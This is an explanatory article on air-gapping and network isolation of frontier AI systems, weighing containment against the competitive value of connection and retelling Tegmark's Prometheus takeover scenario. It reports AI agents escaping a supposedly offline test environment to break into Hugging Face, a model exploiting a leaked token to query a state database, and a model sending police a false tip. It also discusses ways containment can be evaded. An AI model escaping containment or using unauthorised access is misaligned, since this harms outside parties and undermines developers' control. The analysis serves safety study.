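# Isolating an AI system from the internet, and the strategic advantage of connecting it

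## What isolation and connection mean

Isolating an AI system means cutting it off, wholly or partly, from networks that its developer does not control, above all the internet. Engineers have long isolated sensitive computers to keep intruders out. With advanced AI, they also want to stop the system itself from reaching other people's computers. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), withdrew internet access from some of their work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

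Suppose a company runs its best model in a data centre with no connection to the outside. The model works as an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a code environment. Its task is AI research, so it proposes changes to the next model, writes the code, runs the experiment and reads the results. A rival company has a model about as good, and copies of it browse the web, answer customers, write software for pay and bargain with suppliers. When a university posts a faster way to train models, the rival's system can read the paper within the hour. At the isolated data centre, someone has to notice the paper, decide it is worth having, check the file and carry it in. But if the rival's system goes wrong, it may do so on a hospital's server or a government website, while a fault in the isolated system stays in the building. The first company has to decide whether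 that protection is worth the delay, and whether it can keep its system isolated for as long as the competition lasts.

### The degrees of isolation

The closed building and the open web are the two ends of a range.

| Arrangement | What can go in | What can come out |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap: physical separation from every outside network | Whatever people carry in | Whatever people carry out |
| Network isolation: software and network rules block the route to the internet, while some cables and services stay connected | Data and instructions over the remaining connections | Results over the same connections, and anything that gets past a faulty rule |
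| Offline copy of the web: stored and indexed pages inside an isolated network | The same as under network isolation, plus web pages as they stood on the day of copying | The same as under network isolation; searches and clicks end at the copy |
| Approved list: the system can reach named sites and nothing else | Current content from those sites | Requests to those sites, with whatever data the requests contain |
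| Live access: the system can read and act on real websites and services as they are now | Anything on the internet | Messages, orders, code and completed forms, sent to anyone |

An air gap leaves people as the only link between an AI system and the outside world. When people read the system's output and decide what to take outside, they form a human-mediated channel. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommended air-gapped AI for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. A data diode is a related measure that uses hardware to physically limit data flow to one direction. A diode that points inward could keep supplying a closed system with new web pages while letting nothing out. Current information about the world and the ability to act on it can therefore be provided separately, although live access provides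 both.

When AI companies speak of taking a model offline, they usually mean network isolation. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term that underplays the compromises an inherently connected service requires, and preferred flexible network isolation that lets AI systems work apart from the internet. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on people getting every rule right. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents left an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to a talk by the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan, covered in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, the environment relied on a software setting on a shared cloud machine rather than a physical disconnection, and the agents got around it through one overlooked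 service. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a stricter design in which breaking into a single workload or supporting service should not, by itself, open a way to the internet.

An offline copy of the web changes what information reaches an AI system but not the routes by which data can leave it. OpenAI sells offline search to organisations with strict data rules. According to its help page, *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, pages may be missing because a site blocks automated collection, requires a login, builds its content with scripts, or is too new or too rarely visited to be indexed. OpenAI promises no refresh schedule for any given page, and the results may not show when a page was stored. The company recommends the product for stable research and advises against it where the user needs current facts.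 A stored page can still contain false information or malicious instructions aimed at the model. The product covers only search, whereas the "offline world" that OpenAI built for training also gives agents browsers and computer-use tools, so that they can practise on stored material without touching a live site.

With an approved list, the developer blocks all outgoing traffic except to the destinations on the list. OpenAI, in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, described this as the rule for its research environments and said that it used private links to keep the list short. A useful list can have as few as one entry. For tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* prescribes a sealed environment that connects only to the model's programming interface, the service that takes in text and returns the model's answers, with the access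 keys stored elsewhere. A longer list is more useful but harder to be sure is safe, because an approved site that lets visitors post comments or upload files can also be used to send data out.

### Four activities, four decisions

A developer can isolate a model from the internet during any of four activities without isolating it during the others: training, evaluation, internal research and deployment to customers. Much of training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. Evaluation tests what the model can do and how it behaves. In internal research, the company's own staff use the model.

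The companies' own rules treat testing and customer use differently. OpenAI said in a blog post reported by Engadget that training and "most evaluation" do not need the live internet, yet it sells agents whose purpose is to browse and use applications for people. Anthropic's restrictions on hacking tests do not apply to customers who use its safeguarded models. A customer may therefore have a model with live access while the company keeps a more capable or less restricted version in a sealed test environment.

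A model can be dangerous even if nobody can buy it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest risk level, "irrespective of deployment plans". When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached that level in hacking, it extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools.

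Internal research use is the easiest of the four to overlook. Search Engine Journal reports that an Anthropic researcher was using the model Mythos 5 for ordinary work when it found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. The model used a token to query the underlying database without paying. A ban on internet access during evaluations would not have prevented this. Internal use also helps developers learn about a model's failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by OpenAI's own staff of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that pre-release tests had missed. The October 2026 cutoffs mainly concern training and evaluation, so experience with them is only partly relevant to the closed data centre in the example above, which isolates research use.

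### The system and the project around it

Connecting an AI system to the outside world is different from connecting the project around it, and many disputes about isolation confuse the two. A company can sell, publish, hire, borrow money and lobby ministers while its best system has no outside connection. It can sell an older model, or products that the isolated system designed, once staff have taken the designs out of the isolated environment.

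Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* gives a commercial reason, unrelated to safety, for holding a model back. A company that is far ahead does best to sell access to its model at a high markup. When several companies are level, they make their money from products built on the models. A company with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors with older models cannot match. It would give up most of its revenue from selling model access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea, saying that he wanted the technology in everyone's hands. Withholding a model from customers is different from disconnecting it, since the company may still let the model browse the internet. But the newsletter's reasoning shows that a project can earn money from a system that no outsider uses.

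Isolation can also apply to a model but not to the people training it. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, OpenAI has kept its models offline during training since October 2026, while its researchers stay online and steer their experiments remotely.

### What each side of the choice may supply

Connection may give a system current information, as with the university's paper. It may also let the system act, for example by ordering parts, testing software against the service it must work with, or persuading a stranger. In a statement quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI explained why it was removing internet access but also called that access useful for teaching models to browse. Deployment brings income and user feedback. The project can get much of this benefit by deploying an older model, though feedback on that model may reveal little about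 the faults of a new one.

Convenience for staff may also matter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them. He also doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. His remarks fit an air gap better than network isolation, under which people can still work remotely, as OpenAI's arrangement shows. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) summarises anonymous posts by an OpenAI security engineer who objected to being told simply to unplug the models. He said that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the training environments, which draw on many different resources and tools.

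Setting up isolation and working under it also impose different burdens. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of that was engineering work and paused experiments, which don't measure what a model loses without access to the live web.

But isolation may protect outsiders. While practising on randomly chosen web pages, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. On an offline copy of the page, the tip would not have reached them. Isolation may also lower the chance that the developer loses control. A system that can reach outside computers might copy itself to them or pay people to help it, and switching off the original would then not be enough to stop it. This protection is incomplete because an isolated system can still mislead the staff who read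 its output. Isolation also makes it harder to steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* describes weights as just files, so anyone who copies them has the model.

### Lead, decisive strategic advantage and the two claims

A lead here means the time a rival would need, at its present pace, to reach the leader's current capability. If isolation slows the leader to a fraction *s* of its rival's pace, then each month the rival makes a month's worth of progress and the leader makes only *s* of that. A lead of *L* months therefore shrinks by 1 − *s* months each month and runs out after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. A six-month lead would last five years if the leader moved at nine tenths of the rival's pace, and one year at half the pace. This calculation assumes that nothing leaks and that both paces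 stay constant, which they would not if AI systems began to speed up AI research. In its *Cybersecurity action plan*, OpenAI called the present advantage of democratic countries a "temporary capability lead" and expected it to erode as techniques spread and competitors adapt.

Decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger notion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, which summarizes his book *Superintelligence*, KatjaGrace (2014) notes that the leading projects in his historical cases were ahead by a few months to a few years. Bostrom thinks such a lead could be enough if progress became fast enough, because a project that started just behind could still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed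 a reply to the post, found this unlikely. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. KatjaGrace adds that even an enormously capable AI program might not give anyone such an advantage if different parties controlled its copies, which is roughly what happens when a company sells its model to everyone.

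With these terms in place, the case against permanent isolation comes down to two claims:

1. An AI system that does research without live access loses tactical and competitive value, compared with the same system with live access.
2. A developer or state that wants a decisive strategic advantage must eventually connect its most capable system to outside networks.

Isolation can make a system less valuable without making connection necessary. The system in the closed data centre may work from stale papers, be unable to test its software against live services, and inconvenience everyone who has to fly to Iowa. But if the company began two years ahead and these handicaps slow it by a tenth, its system may still be the first to produce something decisive, such as a method of making far better chips. Staff could carry the design out and a factory could build the chips without the system ever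 connecting to an outside network. Rivals might also isolate their own systems for fear of the same accidents, which would slow everyone.

The hard question is whether people could carry enough of the system's designs and discoveries out, quickly enough and with enough understanding of them. The word "connect" in the second claim must therefore refer to the system and not to the project. If a person walking out with a design counted as connection, the claim would be true by definition, because a discovery has to leave the building before anyone can use it to dominate the world.

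## The argument that a decisive lead requires connection

The argument for the second claim, that a leader must eventually connect its system, turns on what can cross the wall around an isolated system. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decisive lead consists in effects on the outside world, such as new factories, captured markets or weapons that make older ones useless.
2. An AI system can have effects on the outside world only through some channel.
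3. A human-mediated channel is too narrow or too slow to preserve a lead over a rival whose system acts directly.
4. The leader must therefore connect its system or lose the lead.

The first two premises are nearly truisms, and most of the disagreement is about the third. The argument also assumes that a rival connects its system and gets good work out of it.

### What has to cross the wall

The first premise is true by definition, since nobody can dominate a world without affecting it. But the effects may be few and large or many and small, and isolation hinders many small effects far more. In the discussion below KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom, a reader called JoshuaFox suggested that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, could have let the United States dominate the world. Another reader, Lumifer, doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing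 much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Whoever is right, the laboratory had to deliver only a few bombs with instructions, and aircrews could then drop them. An isolated system would find it much harder to maintain a lead that consisted of a million trades, repairs and bargains a day, because each would have to pass through the barrier separately.

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the usual defence of the second premise. According to dw2blog's *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he said in a talk that one might create superhuman AI safely by building it inside a simulated world, giving it no external input or hint of an outside, and going slowly. People could watch the AI, but it could not see their reactions. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers also explained that a perfectly sealed system, from which nothing leaks out, would be useless to its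 makers, because even a useful fact has to reach them and change what they do.

A useful system therefore has a channel, but Chalmers's objection doesn't establish how large the channel must be. A one-page proof and control of a thousand bank accounts are both leaks in his sense. The step from some channel to live access depends on the third premise.

### Answers that people carry out

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "oracle", a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions, and expected even this to be hard to control. An operator might ask it for a better battery, read the reply, have a laboratory build one and take the design to a manufacturer. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, later proposed a version that limits how much information an answer can carry. That limit would suit a choice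 between ten candidate materials better than a request for a blueprint.

Bostrom returned to oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he wrote that an oracle "could give a decisive strategic advantage to its operator". He meant this as a warning, since the operator might have no legitimate claim to such power and much would depend on who chose the questions and who heard the answers. But Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", also thought that a system could confer this advantage without acting for itself. If he was right, the leader does not have to connect its system to the internet to gain a decisive lead.

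How much the delays caused by isolation matter depends on the size of a developer's lead. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, and if one project has an oracle that no competitor can approach, it hardly matters that an answer takes a week to reach the factory. Such delays matter more to a developer only six months ahead of a connected rival, because repeated delays could erode its lead.

### Advice and action

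Branwen's essay is the fullest argument that such delays are fatal. It was a response to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could be built as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation and then acts on the result. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a general AI in "tool mode" would be extraordinarily useful and much safer.

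Branwen gave two reasons why tools would lose, one of them economic. When engineers speed up some steps of a process, the steps they leave alone take up a growing share of the total time, a result called Amdahl's law. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. A competitor without the overseer doesn't have this limit. The better the AI becomes, the more a firm gains by removing the person, and Branwen expected that firms would eventually accept an AI that was worse in other respects in order to do so. His own trading example, Knight Capital, also shows a drawback of speed. The firm's automated trading went wrong, and he observed that with few people involved, it can be hard to find the fault before the losses mount.

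People may also make the output worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. Around 2000, Branwen writes, the human partners won games by choosing well among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. A reader of KatjaGrace's summary cited a later match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, working with the program Rybka, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to the stronger program Stockfish playing alone. Because the team had the weaker program, it is unclear from the match how much Naroditsky helped or hurt.

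The chess evidence concerns people who choose the moves. A person who only carried moves from one computer to another would do no harm beyond adding a delay. But the staff of an isolated project are supposed to judge the information they carry, and their judgement is a large part of the protection. The less they judge, the faster and more accurately they pass information on, and if they stopped judging altogether, the project would in effect have a live connection.

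Branwen's other reason is that systems which act become more intelligent. A system that can choose its next training example learns faster than one that can't. DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games and reached about the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it into positions that the human records didn't contain. A robot arm that practises its best attempt at a grip and then improves on it will make progress, whereas a large file of random arm movements may not contain one successful grip. Branwen lists many other choices a system can make about its own work, including which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, and how to design its successor.

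An isolated system can take nearly all of these actions. AlphaGo did not need the internet to play itself, and the isolated research system in the earlier example also counts as an agent here. So this half of the essay is a strong case against oracles but a weak one against isolated agents. The exceptions are actions that bring in something new from outside the system. Branwen expects an image classifier that can search Google Images for the most informative picture to beat one that can only search its own collection. A large enough offline copy might work for pictures, but not for finding out how a new service behaves today.

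He adds a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool does, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. Given enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse. The same reasoning would make a connected system at least as good as an isolated one, but it leaves out the damage that mistakes can do. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage came from their ability to act on outside systems. A developer that has to investigate and repair such damage may lose time that an isolated competitor would not.

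*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion from the owner's perspective. Suppose an owner asks an advisory system for the best realistic plan that uses only the owner's own resources. The system itself is the owner's most effective resource, so the best plan will probably put it to work. An isolated system could therefore honestly recommend that its owner connect it to the internet. The owner can instead ask for the best plan that keeps the system isolated. The owner then gives up only the difference in value between the two plans, and the argument gives no reason to think that this difference is always large.

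The market has meanwhile developed in line with Branwen's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page supporting a book that campaigns against superintelligence, explains that companies build agents because their users want them and "it makes business sense". This is good evidence about what customers will buy, but little evidence about whether a developer's most capable research system, which customers may never use, has to be on the internet.

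### How much a delay costs

Whether people are too slow a channel depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a round of work takes a connected rival *T* days, and carrying things in and out adds *d* days for the isolated leader. If the two systems are otherwise equal, the leader moves at a fraction *s* = *T* / (*T* + *d*) of the rival's pace. A lead of *L* months then lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months, by the formula from the first section. The table assumes a three-day delay and an initial lead of six months.

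| Length of a round for the rival | Leader's relative pace | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.97 | About 15 years |
| 9 days | 0.75 | 2 years |
| 1 day | 0.25 | 8 months |

The delay is a minor problem when each round takes three months, but a severe one if AI shortens rounds to a day and people work no faster. This is Branwen's point about the trading firm, and it strengthens the third premise, because a human-mediated channel that works well today could later become the slowest part of the process.

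However, the calculation applies only to rounds that include a step outside. If the isolated system invents a training method, tests it on the computers in its own building and builds the next experiment on the result, nobody has to carry anything and *d* is zero. A delay also doesn't slow the leader much if work can continue during it. Staff might take three days to check a chip design while the system starts on another, so each design is finished three days late, but they may finish just as many in a year. The full penalty applies to work in which the system needs the outside result of one step before it can take the next.

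Physical work also reduces the advantage of being connected. If a chip factory takes years to build, a week of checking adds little to the total time, and the connected rival has to wait for its factory too.

But a rival may be able to get an enormous amount of work done without a factory. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky, who had once recommended tool AI, estimated how many workers an AI developer could field. He assumed a system that could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, took 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train, and needed 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run one copy. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each, which he put at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Such a workforce could do research, trade in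 financial markets, pay people to act for it and operate robots from a distance. He wrote that people should still worry about a hostile population of that size if it lived on another planet and could reach Earth only through the internet.

Karnofsky was writing about AI systems that turn against humanity, but the population estimate would apply equally to systems that obey a company. The estimate supports the third premise for work that needs constant contact with other people, such as hiring and bargaining. But the same 300 million workers could do a great deal of research without an internet connection, so the estimate also makes an isolated project look formidable.

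### Light, medium and heavy containment

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) examines isolation from the perspective of the people who would have to work under it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The paper sorts safety measures by the burden each would place on its user. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) adds more examples and predicts who would tolerate such measures.

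| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples | Likely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Comparable to adopting a software library | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes | Researchers who do not expect human-level AI soon |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Outside supervision in real time, specialised hardware | Responsible researchers who may be close to human-level AI |
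| Heavy | Severe loss of performance, convenience or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers as the only output, computing on encrypted data throughout, a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Hardly anyone with competitors |

The 2017 paper predicts that in a competitive setting, heavy measures "would cause anyone applying them to fall behind". This is about the closest the technical literature comes to stating the third premise, but it applies to fewer measures than it seems to. The clearest heavy measure is limiting the system's output to a few multiple-choice answers, which the 2016 paper calls effective but severely damaging to the system's usefulness. A project whose staff take away complete chip designs lets out far more information. Firewalls, on which network isolation largely depends, are listed as a light measure. The air gap is not assigned a level. The 2016 paper says that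 it "imposes significant costs", while the 2017 paper treats a cluster of computers connected to each other but not to the internet as the likely arrangement for a laboratory.

The forecast also rests on judgement, rather than measurement, of how researchers would behave, and it dates from a time when AI projects seldom had agents that browsed the web as part of their work. Isolating a laboratory's system has probably become a greater disadvantage since then. Restrictions that seem moderate when planned can also be a heavy burden in daily use. Babcock and his co-authors point out that researchers may put up with an awkward container for a while and then break an essential part of it to get round a limitation.

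### A hundred readers

A human-mediated channel is narrow compared with the amount of text AI agents could produce. Anthropic put the number of agents on its main internal platform at 30,000 in September 2026. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping, together they would write about 130 billion tokens a day. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so this would be about 97 billion words a day.

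A hundred readers who each managed 250 words a minute for six hours a day would get through 9 million words a day, about one in every 11,000 the agents write. Reading everything would take more than a million people. Only the number of agents comes from Anthropic. The other figures are assumptions, and the assumed writing speed is probably too high because agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. But even if the agents wrote for only a tenth of the day, the readers would miss more than 99.9 per cent of the text.

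One could reply that nobody needs to read it all, since most of those words would be drafts, failed attempts and messages between programs. The head of a large research institute does not read every notebook. Reading 9 million words a day would cover a 300-word report from each of the 30,000 agents, which is more supervision than most offices provide. A hundred readers might therefore be enough if the aim is to use the results.

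The reply weakens as the number of agents grows. With Karnofsky's 300 million copies, the hundred readers could take a 300-word report from one copy in 10,000. Other copies would have to combine and summarise the rest repeatedly, and the project would rely on the AI to recognise which of its findings were worth passing on. It might discard a finding that only an outsider would recognise as valuable, such as a modest improvement in a material that a manufacturer needed. More readers would help a little, but they take decades to gain the necessary experience, while the number of agents can rise with the supply of chips.

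People also have to understand what they read. Branwen reports that the people who rated language model answers for OpenAI were easily fooled by text that was fluent but wrong, outside their knowledge, or in need of long research to verify. He also expects people to check a system less as they come to trust it. So the number of results a person can responsibly approve may be a more important limit than the number of words they can read.

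### Results that are cheap to check

The strength of the human channel therefore depends on the kind of result. According to Branwen, Bostrom noted that the answers to some problems are easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. When checking takes a lot of work, the operator can test a random sample.

Isolation hinders a system least when its output is mathematical proofs, and a system that produced only proofs would lose almost nothing by being isolated. If the system writes a proof in a formal language, an ordinary program can verify every line, and the staff only have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. The proof has to be transferred out only once, and then anyone can use it.

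Engineers can check much of an isolated system's chip design without connecting the system to the internet. They can simulate the design inside the closed building and compare its speed and power use with those of the current design, without understanding how the system arrived at it. Some faults appear only in the finished chip, so a trial production run must follow. That may take months, but a rival with a connected system needs a trial run too. Drug candidates are easy to describe but slow to test, whether or not the system that proposed them is connected.

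A negotiation has no finished answer to check, because each offer depends on the last reply and it may be unclear for years whether a concession was wise. An isolated system can still advise a human negotiator, and little is lost if the other side is also human, since the talks will move at human speed anyway. But if a rival's system bargains with 10,000 suppliers at once, the leader would need thousands of negotiators to match it, each going back and forth to the building that houses the isolated system. If one deal takes 40 exchanges and each trip adds an hour, the deal takes at least 40 hours, however good the advice is.

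Isolation is an even greater handicap in defending a computer network during an attack, because the right response may be valuable for two minutes and useless after that, which leaves no time for review. The isolated system can help beforehand by finding weaknesses and writing repairs, and it can design a simpler defensive program that people inspect once and then install outside. But it cannot adapt minute by minute to an attacker that is also adapting. A leader whose position depended on winning many such fights would have a strong reason to put a capable system on the live network.

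In all of these cases, the most important factors are how many times work has to pass between the isolated system and the outside, and how long each transfer takes. Transferring a thousand-page design once may be easier for an isolated project than exchanging forty short messages.

### Hoarding and trading

A large AI project needs money as well as discoveries, so a secretive leader may not be able to afford to stay ahead. Paul Christiano, in a reply to Bostrom included in KatjaGrace's summary, wrote that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it becomes more useful as more people deploy it. He argued that a group that kept its technology to itself would do further research more slowly than the rest of the world and be overtaken. KatjaGrace doubted that projects would find the choice difficult, because either selling or hoarding would be obviously better in any given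 situation. For example, she thought a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret in order to seize power alone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, argued in 2019 that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) by hoarding its ideas. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* sets out the argument and a mistake he later found in it. He supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. During the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could plausibly have conquered them. At the higher speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and leads of that length are common in technology. A project that used everyone's published ideas and kept its own secret would always have more ideas to work with than anyone else. Investors or a government could cover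 its losses for the few years required.

The mistake was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress everywhere then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars that accelerate one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. If a strong wind, representing published research, supplies 90 per cent of both cars' acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

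Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that a leader responsible for only a small part of general progress would find its lead very hard to keep. He thought that a single company starting with about 30 per cent of the strategically important research might still manage it. A reader then asked whether domination depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, in which case it would not matter that the lead in months was shrinking. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and that his model was rather rough. Nobody in the exchange settled this important question. A lead of 300 secret ideas may be decisive if they include a new weapon, but worthless if they are small savings in computing cost.

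The two men disagreed less about states than about companies. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. A state can tax the whole economy to pay for a project that sells nothing. If a company relies on investors, firms that sell their AI may soon be able to outspend those investors. Selling is also risky because, as Christiano had remarked in the earlier discussion, a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's.

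The dispute matters less for isolation than it first appears to, because a developer can keep a model to itself and still connect it to the internet. A developer can also make money from an isolated model by selling what it designs, as the team in Max Tegmark's Prometheus story does, or by selling the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as search engines do. A project that needs money has reason to seek customers, but only some of the things they buy require its best system to be online.

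The wind in Kokotajlo's example is directly relevant to isolation, because a leader that takes most of its ideas from published work depends on what comes in. If staff bring in every worthwhile paper a week late, the leader stays a week behind on outside ideas, but if they overlook one paper in five, the losses accumulate. Feeding in all new research through an inward-pointing data diode would remove most of this problem.

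### Which system has to connect

Even if people relay information too slowly for some kinds of work, it does not quite follow that a decisive lead requires connection, because a leader has more than one system. By definition, a developer with a six-month lead had a model six months ago that was about as good as the rival's best model today. It can connect that older model to the internet to bargain, trade and defend networks on equal terms, and keep its newest model isolated to do research. The older model still uses computing power that could have gone to research, and it can still do harm. But the leader doesn't fall behind in work that needs the internet, and it keeps gaining wherever the work can be done in isolation.

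However, competing on equal terms is not the same as dominating. The second claim would hold if a decisive advantage had to come from winning fast contests on live networks, because the leader would need its best system there. But the claim would fail if the advantage could come from better chips, weapons or medicines. Bostrom's definition covers both routes equally.

The leader may also have less reason to keep its system isolated as time goes on. Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a temporary way to test a system until its developers could trust it to pursue human values and accept correction. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues assessed the arguments that a developer could use in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They gave isolation a low rating for scalability, meaning how well an argument holds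 up for much more powerful systems. If they are right, a developer that relies on isolation alone gets less protection as its system becomes more powerful, while isolation probably holds the developer back more as rounds of work get faster. The developer would then have to find another reason to trust the system, stop making it more powerful, or accept more risk.

A developer that comes to trust its system might connect it because the danger has passed, whether or not a rival is close behind. Competition forces the decision earlier when the lead is short. A leader one month ahead has only a month-old model to connect while it isolates its newest one. The older model is nearly as capable and nearly as dangerous, so the isolation protects very little. Close rivals also make developers more willing to skimp on safety, and such a leader may connect its newest system long before it has good grounds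 to trust it.

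## Scenarios of an isolated project that tries to win

Several writers have imagined an AI project that isolates its best system from the internet and still hopes to finish ahead of everyone else. These scenarios are stories about the future that their writers try to keep consistent from one step to the next. Readers can look for steps that partly depend on someone online. A scenario can show that a path to power is coherent, but not that it is likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 35 per cent chance of coming true. The writer also chooses how strong the rivals are, which largely determines whether the project can stay isolated and still win.

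### Prometheus and its couriers

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which a secret team, the Omegas, takes over the world using an AI system with no internet connection. Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The team starts the system, named Prometheus, at nine on a Friday morning. Its computers hold a copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, the Library of Congress and much of Facebook. Prometheus can send messages and documents only to one computer, which the team controls. It is good at programming AI systems and at little else. By ten o'clock it has redesigned itself once, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version far exceeds the team's benchmarks.

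That evening the Omegas begin to earn money on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus writes a separate narrow program for each kind of task. Because Prometheus has no internet connection, the team uploads the programs to rented Amazon servers, where they work under thousands of accounts that the team opened earlier in invented names. Each program runs in a sealed virtual machine. For a transcription, the program receives one audio file and returns one text, and the machine then wipes the program's memory. A dollar of server time earns more than two dollars, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the team can double its money three times a day. It limits its earnings to about $1 million a day to avoid attention.

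To keep Prometheus isolated, the Omegas then gave up their first choice of business, selling computer games, which they had expected to make $10 billion before long. Their security specialist objected that a game needs full access to the player's computer, and a program written by Prometheus might spread from there. They ruled out most other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, for the same reason.

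The team turns to animated films, which people can watch and understand before releasing them. Prometheus finishes the first on Sunday night, and a streaming site opens the following Friday. The team buys the advertising and recruits the staff itself because it doesn't trust Prometheus with either job. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three. People could plausibly check this much material. If the site added a 45-minute episode to each of 40 series every day, watching them all would take 30 hours, or about one working day for four people.

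Inventions leave the building in the same way. The Omegas hire scientists and engineers at several sites because they refuse to build automated factories that Prometheus could control. They give these people reports written by Prometheus and pretend that colleagues elsewhere wrote them. Progress depends on how quickly people can understand the reports and build the designs, so Prometheus plans the steps to suit them. Within two years the project has better computer hardware than any before it, which it keeps for itself. Companies that it secretly owns sell the other inventions, including a battery that charges in under a minute.

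The Omegas also launch free news channels within a year of starting Prometheus. After about two years, once viewers trust the channels, the team begins using them to change people's political views. Prometheus's chosen candidates win elections in country after country, and a charitable alliance funded by the Omegas' companies gradually takes over the work of governments until a single power runs the planet. Most of the links between Prometheus and the outside world are journalists, lawyers and politicians, few of whom know that it exists.

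But the air gap is no longer complete once the news business begins. Tegmark writes that Prometheus finds many of the stories by monitoring the internet in real time, which it could not do from a stored copy. A data diode that only lets data in would be enough for this. It would not be enough for the online courses that adapt to each student, or for the unseen trader who beats every investment firm's algorithms, because both have to respond quickly to outsiders. The Omegas might have placed narrow programs outside for these tasks, as they did on Mechanical Turk. Either way, the later stages of the takeover need more than documents that people carry from one computer to another.

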